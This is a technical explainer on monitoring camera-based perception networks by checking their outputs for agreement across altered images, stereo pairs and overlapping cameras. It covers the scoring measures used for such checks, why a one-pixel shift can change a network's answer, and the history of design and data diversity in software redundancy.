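# Checking a perception network against itself: agreement across altered images, stereo pairs and overlapping cameras

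## What it means to check a network against itself

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of what is in the surroundings and where. One way to monitor such a network in operation is to run it more than once on the same scene and compare the results. For example, a car's detector, a network that draws boxes around road users, might find a pedestrian near the left edge of a camera image. Software then mirrors the image and runs the same detector on the copy. The pedestrian should now appear near the right edge, but the detector finds nothing there. Either the second run missed a real pedestrian, or the first run marked one who does not exist. The comparison shows, without anyone having to label the image, that one of the two outputs is wrong, but it does not show which one.

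A car in traffic has no ground truth, the correct answers against which engineers grade a network. A test set has it only because somebody prepared it beforehand. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor for ordinary software can often read the state of the system and test directly whether a required property holds. A monitor for a perception network can't do this, because it would need to know, for example, whether a pedestrian is in the road, which is what the network is there to find out.

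Software testers call a version of this difficulty the oracle problem, and one of their remedies is metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) explains that the tester specifies how a certain change to the input should change the output. A violation of that rule reveals a fault even if the correct output is unknown for both inputs. In *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) used the technique to monitor lane-keeping systems while they run. Their monitor mirrors the camera image, feeds the copy to the driving network and checks whether the new steering angle is the original with its sign reversed. The new angle is used only for this comparison.

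A view is any single input to the network for a scene, whether the original image, an altered copy or a picture from another camera. Self-agreement is how well one network's outputs match across several views of the same scene.

### What follows an alarm

A monitor runs beside the network and raises an alarm when an output looks unreliable. The mildest response is to reject that output and wait for the next image. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list stronger ones: hand control to a less capable but safer system or to a human operator, or shift the robot into a fail-safe mode. A car can also slow down or stop. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that handing over to a driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may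 be unsafe on a highway. They also observe that most studies of monitors do not investigate what the system should do after an alarm. It is therefore unclear how many false alarms a vehicle could tolerate.

How quickly a check raises an alarm also matters. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a perception module that processes ten images a second. At 50 km/h a car travels about 1.4 metres between two such images, so an alarm that needs five images comes about seven metres late. Ayerdi and colleagues combine the scores of several past images so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm, but this also delays the alarm.

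Some alarms are used long after the drive, when engineers can store the flagged images, have people label them and retrain the network on them. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) had this use largely in mind in *Failing to Learn*. Because a label-free check needs no annotation in advance, engineers can search even human-driven test miles and old archives of sensor data for a detector's mistakes. A false alarm then takes up a few seconds of an annotator's time, whereas on the road it might cause a needless stop.

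### Scores, thresholds and kinds of error

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Its confidence is the largest $p_i$ on the unaltered image, also called the maximum softmax probability. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. With logits of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car", the margin is 2 and the confidence is about 0.84.

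The softmax formula does not guarantee that a prediction with a confidence of 0.84 is right 84 times in a hundred. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.98 without changing the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as merely a normalisation, and one that often yields overconfident predictions. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled around 4,000 of the pictures as some digit with a probability above 0.95. A second view is attractive partly because confidence can fail in this way. However, the first run already produces a confidence value, so any check that needs more runs has to be compared with it.

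*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes how a detector handles many objects at once: it proposes candidate boxes, each with a class and a score, and a threshold determines which boxes it reports. The same threshold gives different rates of missed objects and false alarms in clear weather and in fog. The threshold also affects comparisons between views. At a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.52 in the original image and 0.49 in the mirrored copy counts as found in the first and missed in the second, although the scores differ by only 0.03.

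Cheng and colleagues distinguish four ways a detector's output can be wrong. It can miss an object (a false negative), report one that isn't there (a false positive), assign the wrong class, or draw a box of the wrong size. Missed objects are hard to catch from confidence scores because there may be no candidate box left to carry a low score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call such a failure silent because the software that plans the car's path receives no sign that anything is missing. When they tested a detector for lidar, a laser-based range sensor, its highest score in a frame was worse than chance at predicting whether it had missed something. They suggest this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so have higher top scores. A second view can help because an object missed in one picture may appear as a scored box in the other.

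### Where a second view comes from

The least demanding check compares the network's output on an image with its output on an altered copy, which takes one more run of the network and no new hardware. Ayerdi and colleagues mirror the image, darken it, raise its contrast, add slight noise or blur it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six mild changes for classifiers: a small rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The alteration has to stay within what the network should be able to handle. Ayerdi and colleagues exclude copies that don't look like real camera images, since an engineer would learn little about the original from disagreement on those. An altered copy also adds no new observation of the scene, so a pedestrian hidden by a van in the original is hidden in every copy.

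A stereo pair is two images taken at the same moment by cameras a known distance apart. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, called disparity, is larger for nearer objects. Ramanagopal and colleagues run the detector on both images, use the disparity to move each box from the right image to the left one, and look for moved boxes that match no detection there. Each unmatched box may mark an object the detector missed. Computing disparity involves matching small patches of the two images without recognizing what they contain, so this step does not depend on the detector being checked. It has its own errors, especially for small objects, and an object visible to the right camera may be hidden from the left.

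Many vehicles also carry several cameras whose fields of view overlap. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use images from different cameras on one simulated car to produce several "versions" of a detection result, much as if they came from separate detectors. Images from cameras further apart can differ more in angle, background and light, which gives the network a better chance of recognising in one image what it missed in another. These differences also make it harder to match boxes between images, and both outputs are more often correct but different.

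### Comparing outputs and averaging them

Test-time augmentation means running a trained network on altered copies of an input. It has two uses that are easy to confuse. Most often, the purpose is to get a better prediction. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), for instance, studies networks that classify tissue images and averages their outputs over as many as eight flipped and rotated versions of each image to produce one prediction. The other use is monitoring, which keeps the outputs separate and measures how much they differ. Kalita and Singh make the same distinction, using agreement to score reliability without changing the prediction.

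Averaging a network's outputs can hide the disagreement a monitor looks for. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 on the mirrored copy. The average is 0.6, the same as if both runs had returned 0.6, so a system that acts on anything above 0.5 treats the two cases alike. The conflict does pull the average below the original 0.9, but the average alone doesn't show whether the runs disagreed.

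The same issue arises when a detector's results on several versions of an image are combined by voting. Nagao and Machida describe rules that group overlapping boxes of the same class and then decide which groups to keep. An "affirmative" rule keeps every box found in any version, so it recovers objects missed in some versions but also keeps every false detection. A "unanimous" rule keeps only what was found in all versions, so it drops false detections that appear in only some of them but also loses any object missed in even one. Both rules resolve disagreements by a fixed policy, whereas a monitor reports them. A system can do both. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that a detector that already combines results from several altered copies could replace the plain one in their stereo check.

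### Self-comparison among other monitors

Surveys of runtime monitoring classify this method differently. Rahman and colleagues sort monitors into those that learn from past failures, those that look for inconsistencies and those that estimate uncertainty, and they put both the stereo check and an error measure based on mirrored images under inconsistency. Ferreira and colleagues sort by what the monitor reads, so they place sensitivity to altered inputs under output monitoring, alongside ensembles of several networks, and treat the second camera as an external sensor. The nearest category in Cheng and colleagues' scheme is redundancy, though whether a second run of the same network counts as redundant can be answered formally. Recent work on driving uses the inconsistency label more narrowly. *LFA* (2026) reserves it for disagreement across sensors or perception algorithms and lists the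 need for additional inputs as a drawback, and Yatbaz and colleagues add that extra sensors purely for monitoring are not always economical in production cars. This objection does not apply to altered copies, which need no extra sensor, and applies little to cameras that a car already carries. The remaining drawback is the extra computation, which Ferreira and colleagues regard as a primary limitation of input-perturbation checks in systems that must respond in real time.

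### Grading a monitor

Researchers grade monitors on labelled data, where they know which outputs were wrong. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, it can overstate how useful a monitor is when it must catch nearly every error. The best version of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, but it had to flag about 76% of the frames without a missed object to catch 95% of the frames with one.

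Average precision measures the performance of detectors and of monitors that flag particular objects. Precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the system reports. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, and average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. The result depends on what counts as an item. Ramanagopal and colleagues compute average precision over the mismatches their comparison finds, so the calculation leaves out any object that the detector missed in both images.

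### What agreement leaves open

Disagreement and agreement are not equally strong evidence. If the two views should produce matching outputs, a mismatch proves that at least one output is wrong. Both can be wrong if the two runs report different classes, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist. The error may not matter for the drive, since the output for the altered copy can be wrong while the output the car acts on is right. Ayerdi and colleagues accept this but argue that the alarm is still informative, because a network that fails on a close and realistic variant of an image is probably unreliable on the image itself.

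A match proves much less. Both outputs may be right, or the network may have made the same mistake twice. Invented numbers show how the cases divide. Let 100 pedestrians appear before a detector that misses ten of them in the original images:

| Original image | Mirrored copy | Pedestrians | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | 85 | agreement, correct |
| found | missed | 5 | alarm, original output correct |
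| missed | found | 4 | alarm, original output wrong |
| missed | missed | 6 | agreement, wrong |

The comparison raises nine alarms, and four of them reveal a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. Six of the 91 cases of agreement are still errors, so the error rate is about 6.6% when the results agree, compared with 10% overall. Agreement is therefore still far from proof that the network is right. If the network had repeated all ten misses in the mirrored copy, the monitor would have caught none of them.

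The four exposed misses are scattered errors, which appear on some views of a scene but not others. The six that stay hidden are repeated errors, which the network makes alike on every view. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their own system cannot flag an object that the detector never detects. Nagao and Machida likewise note that no voting rule can correct an error that all versions share. The underlying distinction, in Kalita and Singh's terms, is between accuracy, which is agreement with the true label, and consistency, which is the model's agreement with itself.

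How useful agreement is therefore depends on what share of a given network's errors are scattered rather than repeated, and only experiments can measure that. It also depends on whether the scattered errors are mostly ones where the network's confidence was already low, which is Kalita and Singh's central question. If they are, the low confidence on the first run was enough to flag them, and the extra runs added no information.

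## Deciding whether two outputs agree

A check that compares two runs needs a rule for what the second output should be, given the first. For a class label the rule is usually that nothing changes: a photograph of a cyclist still shows a cyclist when it is slightly darker. Write $x$ for the original image, $T$ for the alteration and $f$ for the network. The output is invariant under $T$ if

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

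A box can't follow this rule when software mirrors the image, because the pedestrian moves to the other side. The box should move too, and in a known way. This property is equivariance:

$$f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

Here $T'$ is the change in the output that corresponds to the change $T$ in the image. If $T$ mirrors an image $W$ pixels wide from left to right, $T'$ turns a box that spans $x_1$ to $x_2$ into one that spans $W - x_2$ to $W - x_1$ and keeps its class the same. In the lane-keeping monitor of Ayerdi and colleagues, $T'$ reverses the sign of the steering angle. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ leaves the output unchanged.

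Both formulas describe the network, but whether a violation reveals an error also depends on the correct answers. Let $y(x)$ be the correct answer for image $x$. An alteration is valid for a check if the correct answers follow the same rule, $y(Tx) = T'y(x)$. If the network is right on both images, then $f(Tx) = y(Tx) = T'y(x) = T'f(x)$, so the outputs match. A mismatch under a valid alteration therefore proves that at least one output is wrong. With an invalid alteration, even a perfect network would fail the check.

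### From two images to one score

For a detector and a mirrored copy, the check has six steps:

1. Alter the image.
2. Run the same network on the copy.
3. Map the output back by undoing $T'$, so that both outputs refer to the original image.
4. Match the boxes that should describe the same object.
5. Score how well they agree.
6. Compare the score with a threshold and raise an alarm if agreement is too low.

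Suppose the image is 1280 pixels wide and the detector draws a box from x = 300 to x = 420. In the mirrored copy, it draws one from x = 862 to x = 978. These boxes don't overlap as they stand, but mapping the second one back gives edges at 1280 − 978 = 302 and 1280 − 862 = 418. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes have the same top and bottom edges, the IoU is 116/120 = 0.97, far above a typical threshold of 0.5.

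IoU is stricter on small objects. A difference of two pixels at each edge barely matters for a box 120 pixels wide, but for a distant pedestrian 7 pixels wide it lowers the IoU to 3/7 = 0.43, which counts as a mismatch. With a fixed threshold, the monitor will raise more alarms about distant objects even if the detector's boxes are equally precise in pixels at every distance.

Crowded scenes make matching harder. Suppose the original image contains boxes A and B, and the copy contains P and Q after mapping back. A overlaps P with an IoU of 0.60 and Q with 0.55, while B overlaps P with 0.55 and Q with only 0.10. A program that takes the best pair first joins A to P. B and Q then overlap too little to match, which produces a false alarm. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total overlap. It joins A to Q and B to P, for a total of 1.10 against 0.70, and every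 box has a match. The program should first set overlaps below the threshold to zero, or two poor matches could displace one good one.

Unmatched boxes are objects the detector found in only one view. One score for the whole image is twice the number of matched pairs divided by the total number of boxes across the two views. If neither view contains a box, this gives 0/0, and the program has to treat the case as agreement.

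A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so no matching is needed. The software mirrors the second label map back and counts the share of pixels with the same class in both. Large regions dominate this share. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 0.4% of a 1280 × 720 image, so if the pedestrian is missing from one map, the two still agree on 99.6% of pixels. Computing the IoU separately for each class reveals the disagreement, because the value for "pedestrian" drops to zero.

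### Comparing class probabilities

For classifiers, Kalita and Singh use two simple scores. Label stability is the share of the $K$ altered copies on which the predicted class stays the same:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction for the original and $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ the prediction for copy $k$. Confidence deviation is the average change in confidence, $D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |c - c^{(k)}|$. It has a blind spot, which Kalita and Singh point out: if the network is 90% sure of "pedestrian" on the original and 90% sure of "cyclist" on the copy, its confidence hasn't changed and $D$ is zero.

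Comparing all the class probabilities removes the blind spot. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities $p$ for the original and $q$ for the copy:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on the original image. The scores for two possible copies are:

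| Probabilities on the copy | Same label? | Change of confidence | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | no | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.98 |

Label stability misses the weakening in the top row, and confidence deviation misses the reversal in the bottom row. Bahat and colleagues report that several other distances between probability distributions behave much like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so using the whole distribution probably matters more than which distance is used.

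Each of these scores needs a threshold. An engineer can set one without labels by choosing an acceptable alarm rate, for instance by flagging the 5% of images with the largest divergence. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, that is one alarm every two seconds on average.

When a method uses several altered copies of an image, it has to combine their scores. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, use a second, small network to do this. They make five altered copies by flipping the image, blurring it horizontally, turning it grey, raising its contrast and adjusting its brightness curve. The small network receives the highest logits from the original and the five copies, in the order set by the original, and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong. It learns from labelled images, so the method needs labels before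 deployment but not during operation.

Some networks output an embedding, a long list of numbers that other software uses. Two embeddings are almost never identical, so the check has to measure the distance between them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, scale all embeddings to length one and measure either the largest angle between the embeddings of any two altered versions of an image or the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of those embeddings. The distance alone doesn't show whether a change matters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, therefore search 1,300 other images of the same class for the one with the most similar embedding, and count a change only if the search returns a different image after the alteration.

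Embeddings can also change a lot while the final answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports this in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. A check that compares only the answers can't detect these changes.

### Alterations that break the rule

A mirrored turn-left sign is a turn-right sign, so a classifier that returns "turn left" for both images satisfies the invariance formula but is wrong on the mirrored one. The check is valid if $T'$ swaps the two labels. No swap works for a speed-limit sign, because its mirror image isn't a real sign. Bahat and colleagues regard horizontal flips as natural because the world is largely symmetric between left and right, but they concede that they have no principled definition of a natural alteration and rely on intuition.

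If a crop cuts a pedestrian out of the image, the correct output for the copy does not include that pedestrian. $T'$ must therefore delete every box that lies outside the crop and trim those that cross its edge. When only an arm remains visible, it is unclear whether the detector should still report a person, so it is safer to ignore objects at the border. Rotation causes the same problem at the corners of the image.

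An alteration can also leave an image unchanged, in which case the network receives the same input twice and its outputs must agree. Kalita and Singh rotated images by 2°, which changed none of the images in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans 28 pixels wide. At that size, the rotation moves even the outermost pixels by less than half a pixel along either axis, and rounding to the nearest pixel puts them back. Because the rotation was one of six alterations, every scan automatically received a sixth of the maximum label stability.

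At the other extreme, an alteration may be strong enough to change the correct answer. The threshold depends on the task. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated images by 30° in either direction. The answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" should stay the same, but one of their test sets also includes the question "Is the squirrel climbing up?", whose answer depends on orientation.

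Disagreement is harder to interpret when the alteration adds content to the image. Wani and colleagues placed boxes over images and asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about them. Empty boxes changed 4.3% of its answers, boxes with random letters changed 6.4%, and boxes with text naming an answer changed 19.2%. Most of the disagreements in the last group arise because the model treats the text as an instruction, so they are weak evidence of how well it recognises objects.

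The altered images must also be checked to confirm that they still show their original class. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model label 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones without telling it the original class, and it gave the original class for all 420. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because each alteration had only 20 images per dataset, and 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The test also left out the retinal scans, and no human looked at the images.

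### How strongly each alteration acts

The size of a change in the pixels may not predict its effect on the network. Kalita and Singh measured both. For every alteration, they computed the distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) and the share of predictions that changed, averaged over four convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

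| Alteration | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: labels changed | OCTMNIST: distance | OCTMNIST: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness up 10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Slight noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast up 10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

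On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images half as far as brightness did but changed almost eight times as many labels. A plausible explanation is that brightness affects all pixels alike, whereas compression disturbs fine detail, and a photograph only 32 pixels wide has little fine detail to lose. The lower rates for JPEG on two sets of larger photographs (5.1% and 3.2%) fit this explanation, but those sets also differ from CIFAR-10 in other ways.

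Label stability gives each alteration equal weight, so the alteration that changes the most predicted labels has the most influence on the score. JPEG compression causes about 42% of all label changes on CIFAR-10 and noise causes about 47% on OCTMNIST, so the score largely reflects sensitivity to compression on the first dataset and to noise on the second. An engineer who adopts a list of alterations from elsewhere should measure each one's share of label changes on images from the actual camera, which requires no ground-truth labels.

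### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Convolutional networks were long thought to be unaffected by shifting an image by a pixel, because they slide the same small filters over the whole image, so a filter's responses should move with the object. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes the ideal as an internal representation that shifts with the image (equivariance) and a final label that stays the same (invariance).

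Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why a small shift of the image can change a real network's output. To save computation, many layers keep only every second response, or fewer. Suppose a filter responds only when it is centred exactly on a wheel, and the layer keeps only the responses at even pixels. If the wheel starts at an even pixel and the image shifts by one pixel, the wheel moves to an odd pixel and the layer discards the response.

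Max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each small window, has the same weakness. Keeping the larger of each pair in 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the values by one place, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits this layer into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding some of the results, and proposes a blur between these steps. The blur helps because discarding values is harmless only if the responses vary slowly from pixel to pixel, a condition that comes from the sampling theorem in signal processing.

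The effect builds up over the layers. Azulay and Weiss calculate that one widely used network, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only every 60th position in each direction by its final layers, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts. In their tests, a one-pixel change altered up to 30% of predictions when they shrank the images and placed them on a black background. With ordinary crops of full-size images, the rate was between 5% and 14% for three common networks.

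Training on shifted and flipped images doesn't remove the effect. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn invariance only for images similar to those in the training set. Bahat and colleagues add that a network can learn the right label for an image and its mirrored copy separately, without learning to treat the two alike. They compared classifiers trained with and without flipped images and saw no meaningful difference in how well flips exposed errors.

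Changes to the architecture are more effective. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, let the image content determine which positions a layer keeps, so the same responses survive a shift. Their networks gave the same label under every shift tested, even before training. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, applied this technique to vision transformers, which are similarly sensitive to shifts because they cut the image into patches. Their tests used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. Two standard transformers kept their label in 84% and 91% of cases, and the adaptive versions kept it in 100%.

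This perfect consistency is a drawback for a monitor. The larger of the two adaptive transformers was right on 81.3% of test images. Its answer never changed under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, so a check based on them would have missed all its errors, which occurred on nearly 19% of the images. Agreement is informative only if the outputs could have differed, so an engineer has to avoid alterations to which the architecture is invariant by construction.

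### How often current models disagree with themselves

When a camera turns slightly, new content enters on one side of the image and old content leaves on the other, unlike in a cyclic shift. Shifman and Weiss imitate this by moving a crop one pixel within a larger image. DINOv2, a large network from Meta that supplies embeddings for many other systems, gave the same label after 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts, but its nearest neighbour stayed the same after only 84.8%. For OpenCLIP, an openly available model trained on images with captions, the figures were 94.4% and 82.0%.

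Comparing labels can catch only some of a network's errors. DINOv2 was wrong on about 16% of the images, but a random one-pixel shift changed only 2.4% of its labels. Even if every changed label had been wrong to begin with, the check would have flagged at most 15% of the errors. Trying every one-pixel shift raises this limit to about 41%, but each shift requires another run of the network. Comparing embeddings or full probabilities gives a monitor more information than comparing labels.

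Vision-language models are no steadier. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, at least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Both models have since been superseded, but Wani and colleagues found similar behavior in the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, and the larger models they tested were no more stable.

The rate of disagreement depends on whether trials or images are counted. A single shift changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, but 16.8% of images had at least one shift that changed the answer. Across all types of alteration, the answer changed in 7.9% of individual trials and at least once for 37.6% of images. A monitor that raises an alarm at any disagreement will therefore raise more alarms as views are added, but one that uses the share of disagreeing views will not necessarily do so.

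Wani and colleagues also found that shifting the images changed 694 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. In these cases, the answer for the shifted copy was correct almost as often as the answer for the original.

### The cost of extra runs

Checking $N$ images with $K$ altered copies each takes $N(K+1)$ runs of the network. With six alterations, Kalita and Singh needed seven runs per image, and on a laptop graphics card the procedure took 7.9 to 15.2 times as long as a single run. The slowdown exceeds seven probably because producing the copies also takes time. This would also explain why MobileNetV2, a network designed to run quickly, had the largest slowdown.

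At ten images a second, a detector that needs 50 milliseconds per image has just enough time to process the original and one mirrored copy in the 100 milliseconds before the next image. Processing the original and six copies one after another would take at least 350 milliseconds. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

Using fewer copies takes less computation but makes the score depend more on which alterations the engineer chooses. Kalita and Singh ranked their classifiers by average consistency with all six alterations and again with smaller sets, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.44 with one alteration, 0.68 with three and 0.88 with five. If only the strength of one alteration varies, spacing the levels evenly reduces the number of runs needed. Liu and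 colleagues found that five evenly spaced levels of JPEG compression captured nearly the full spread of embeddings, whereas randomly chosen levels required about 20.

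## When a second run counts as redundancy

Extra runs take time, and the usual reason for them is redundancy: when one part of a system fails, another can take over or at least reveal the failure. Redundancy works well for parts that wear out. Suppose a machine has two identical pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are unrelated, the chance that both pumps fail on the same day is 1 in a million. Software doesn't wear out; it fails because its design contains a mistake, and an exact copy contains the same mistake. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that duplicating hardware helps a lot because wear-out failures are independent, but that the same conclusion does not follow directly for software.

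Like ordinary software, a trained network run twice on an identical image normally gives the same output, whether that output is right or wrong. The outputs differ only if the hardware malfunctions, for example when a memory cell briefly holds a wrong value. Rapita Systems' *Is it possible to use diversity on a single processor* describes comparing two runs as a common way to detect such temporary faults. A second run on an identical image therefore provides redundancy against temporary hardware faults but not against the network's own errors. Exposing those errors requires changing either the program or the data between runs.

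### Separate programs for one task

Design diversity aims to tolerate faults by running separately built programs on the same task. In its best-known form, N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs receive the same input, and a voter passes on the majority output. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists systems that use diverse software in railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection. The hope is that separate teams make different mistakes. The strongest version of this assumes that the programs fail independently, so that two programs with failure probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$ fail together with probability $P_A P_B$.

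In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program ran on a million random test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict.

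Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Bishop's reservation is about the task. The specification joins many conditions with OR, so a wrongly computed condition affects the result only when all the others are false. All the programs run on the same test cases, so unrelated mistakes tend to surface on the same ones, where the other conditions are false. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise the rate of joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would make the interceptor program something of a worst case.

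Other experiments had little masking and still found joint failures. In a NASA experiment with an inertial guidance program, a vote among three versions reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four compared with a single version. Bishop puts the factor at about 13 in a later flight-control experiment with better-tested programs. Both gains are useful, but far smaller than they would be if the versions' rare failures were independent.

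### One program on different data

Data diversity is a way to tolerate faults by running the same program on different but equivalent inputs. Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed it in *Data diversity* as a counterpart to design diversity. They reasoned that programs often fail only in special cases, so a small change to the input may be enough to avoid the failure. Their term for producing an equivalent input is "re-expression." For example, if a program uses only the relative positions of some points, software can shift or rotate the coordinate system without losing information. It can also slightly change readings from an inaccurate sensor, because any value within the sensor's tolerance is as good as the original.

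Whether re-expression helps depends on the failure region, the set of inputs on which the program fails. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes an early version of the paper with maps of these regions for two faults in the interceptor programs. Each map varies two radar coordinates and holds all other inputs fixed. At the maps' resolution, both regions were solid, meaning that the program failed at every point inside their boundaries. One region had about 40 billion times the area of the other, so a tiny change of input that escapes the small region would not escape the large one.

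To test re-expression, Ammann and Knight moved each radar point a short distance in a random direction. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the distances were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For the fault they examined at all three distances, larger moves made a repeated failure less likely. At a distance of 0.01, the chance varied widely from fault to fault. An altered image likewise has to differ enough from the original to fall outside the failure region, but not so much that the correct answer changes in an unknown way.

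The paper describes two ways to use re-expressed data. An N-copy system runs copies of one program on different versions of the data and takes a vote on the outputs. Comparing a network's outputs on an image and its mirror image is an N-copy system with two copies, except that disagreement raises an alarm instead of being settled by a vote. A retry block runs the program once, applies an acceptance test to the output, and tries again with re-expressed data only if the output fails. This saves computation, but it requires a test that recognises a wrong output, and a perception system in traffic has no such test.

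Extra views are limited in the same way as retries in a retry block. Let $p$ be the chance that the program fails on the original data, and $Q$ the chance that it fails again on re-expressed data. With a perfect acceptance test, the first run and $n$ retries all fail with probability $pQ^n$. $Q$ differs between failures, so the overall probability is $p$ times the average of $Q^n$. If $Q$ is 0.5 for every failure, two retries leave a quarter of the failures unresolved. If $Q$ is 0 for half of the failures and 1 for the rest, the average $Q$ is still 0.5, but half of the failures remain after any number of retries.

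The Virginia group later studied data diversity as a way to detect errors, which is closer to monitoring. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) inserted faults into several pieces of commercial software. They ran the faulty programs on sets of inputs that should produce identical or simply related outputs, and looked for unexpected differences. They concluded that data diversity can detect errors effectively. The result supports the principle, but a trained network's errors can affect whole categories of scenes, and inserted programming faults may behave quite differently.

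### Diverse redundancy today

*Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines both kinds of diversity by running separately built programs, each on a different input. In the simplest example, three programs compute the sine function, one for the angle $i$, another for $\pi - i$ and the third for $\pi + i$. The first two outputs should be equal, and the third should be the same number with the opposite sign.

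With three outputs, the system can also identify the wrong one if at most one is wrong. If the output for $i$ conflicts with both others, the system rejects it and reconstructs the answer from another output. A monitor could apply the same rule to an image and two altered copies. But the assumption that at most one output is wrong is doubtful for a single network, because a scene that is hard to recognise can make all three wrong.

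Di Giandomenico and colleagues mention earlier proposals that run copies of one program on altered inputs, but they use different programs because identical ones may share a design fault. They evaluate their design by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to defeat it, so their results don't show how many accidental errors it would catch.

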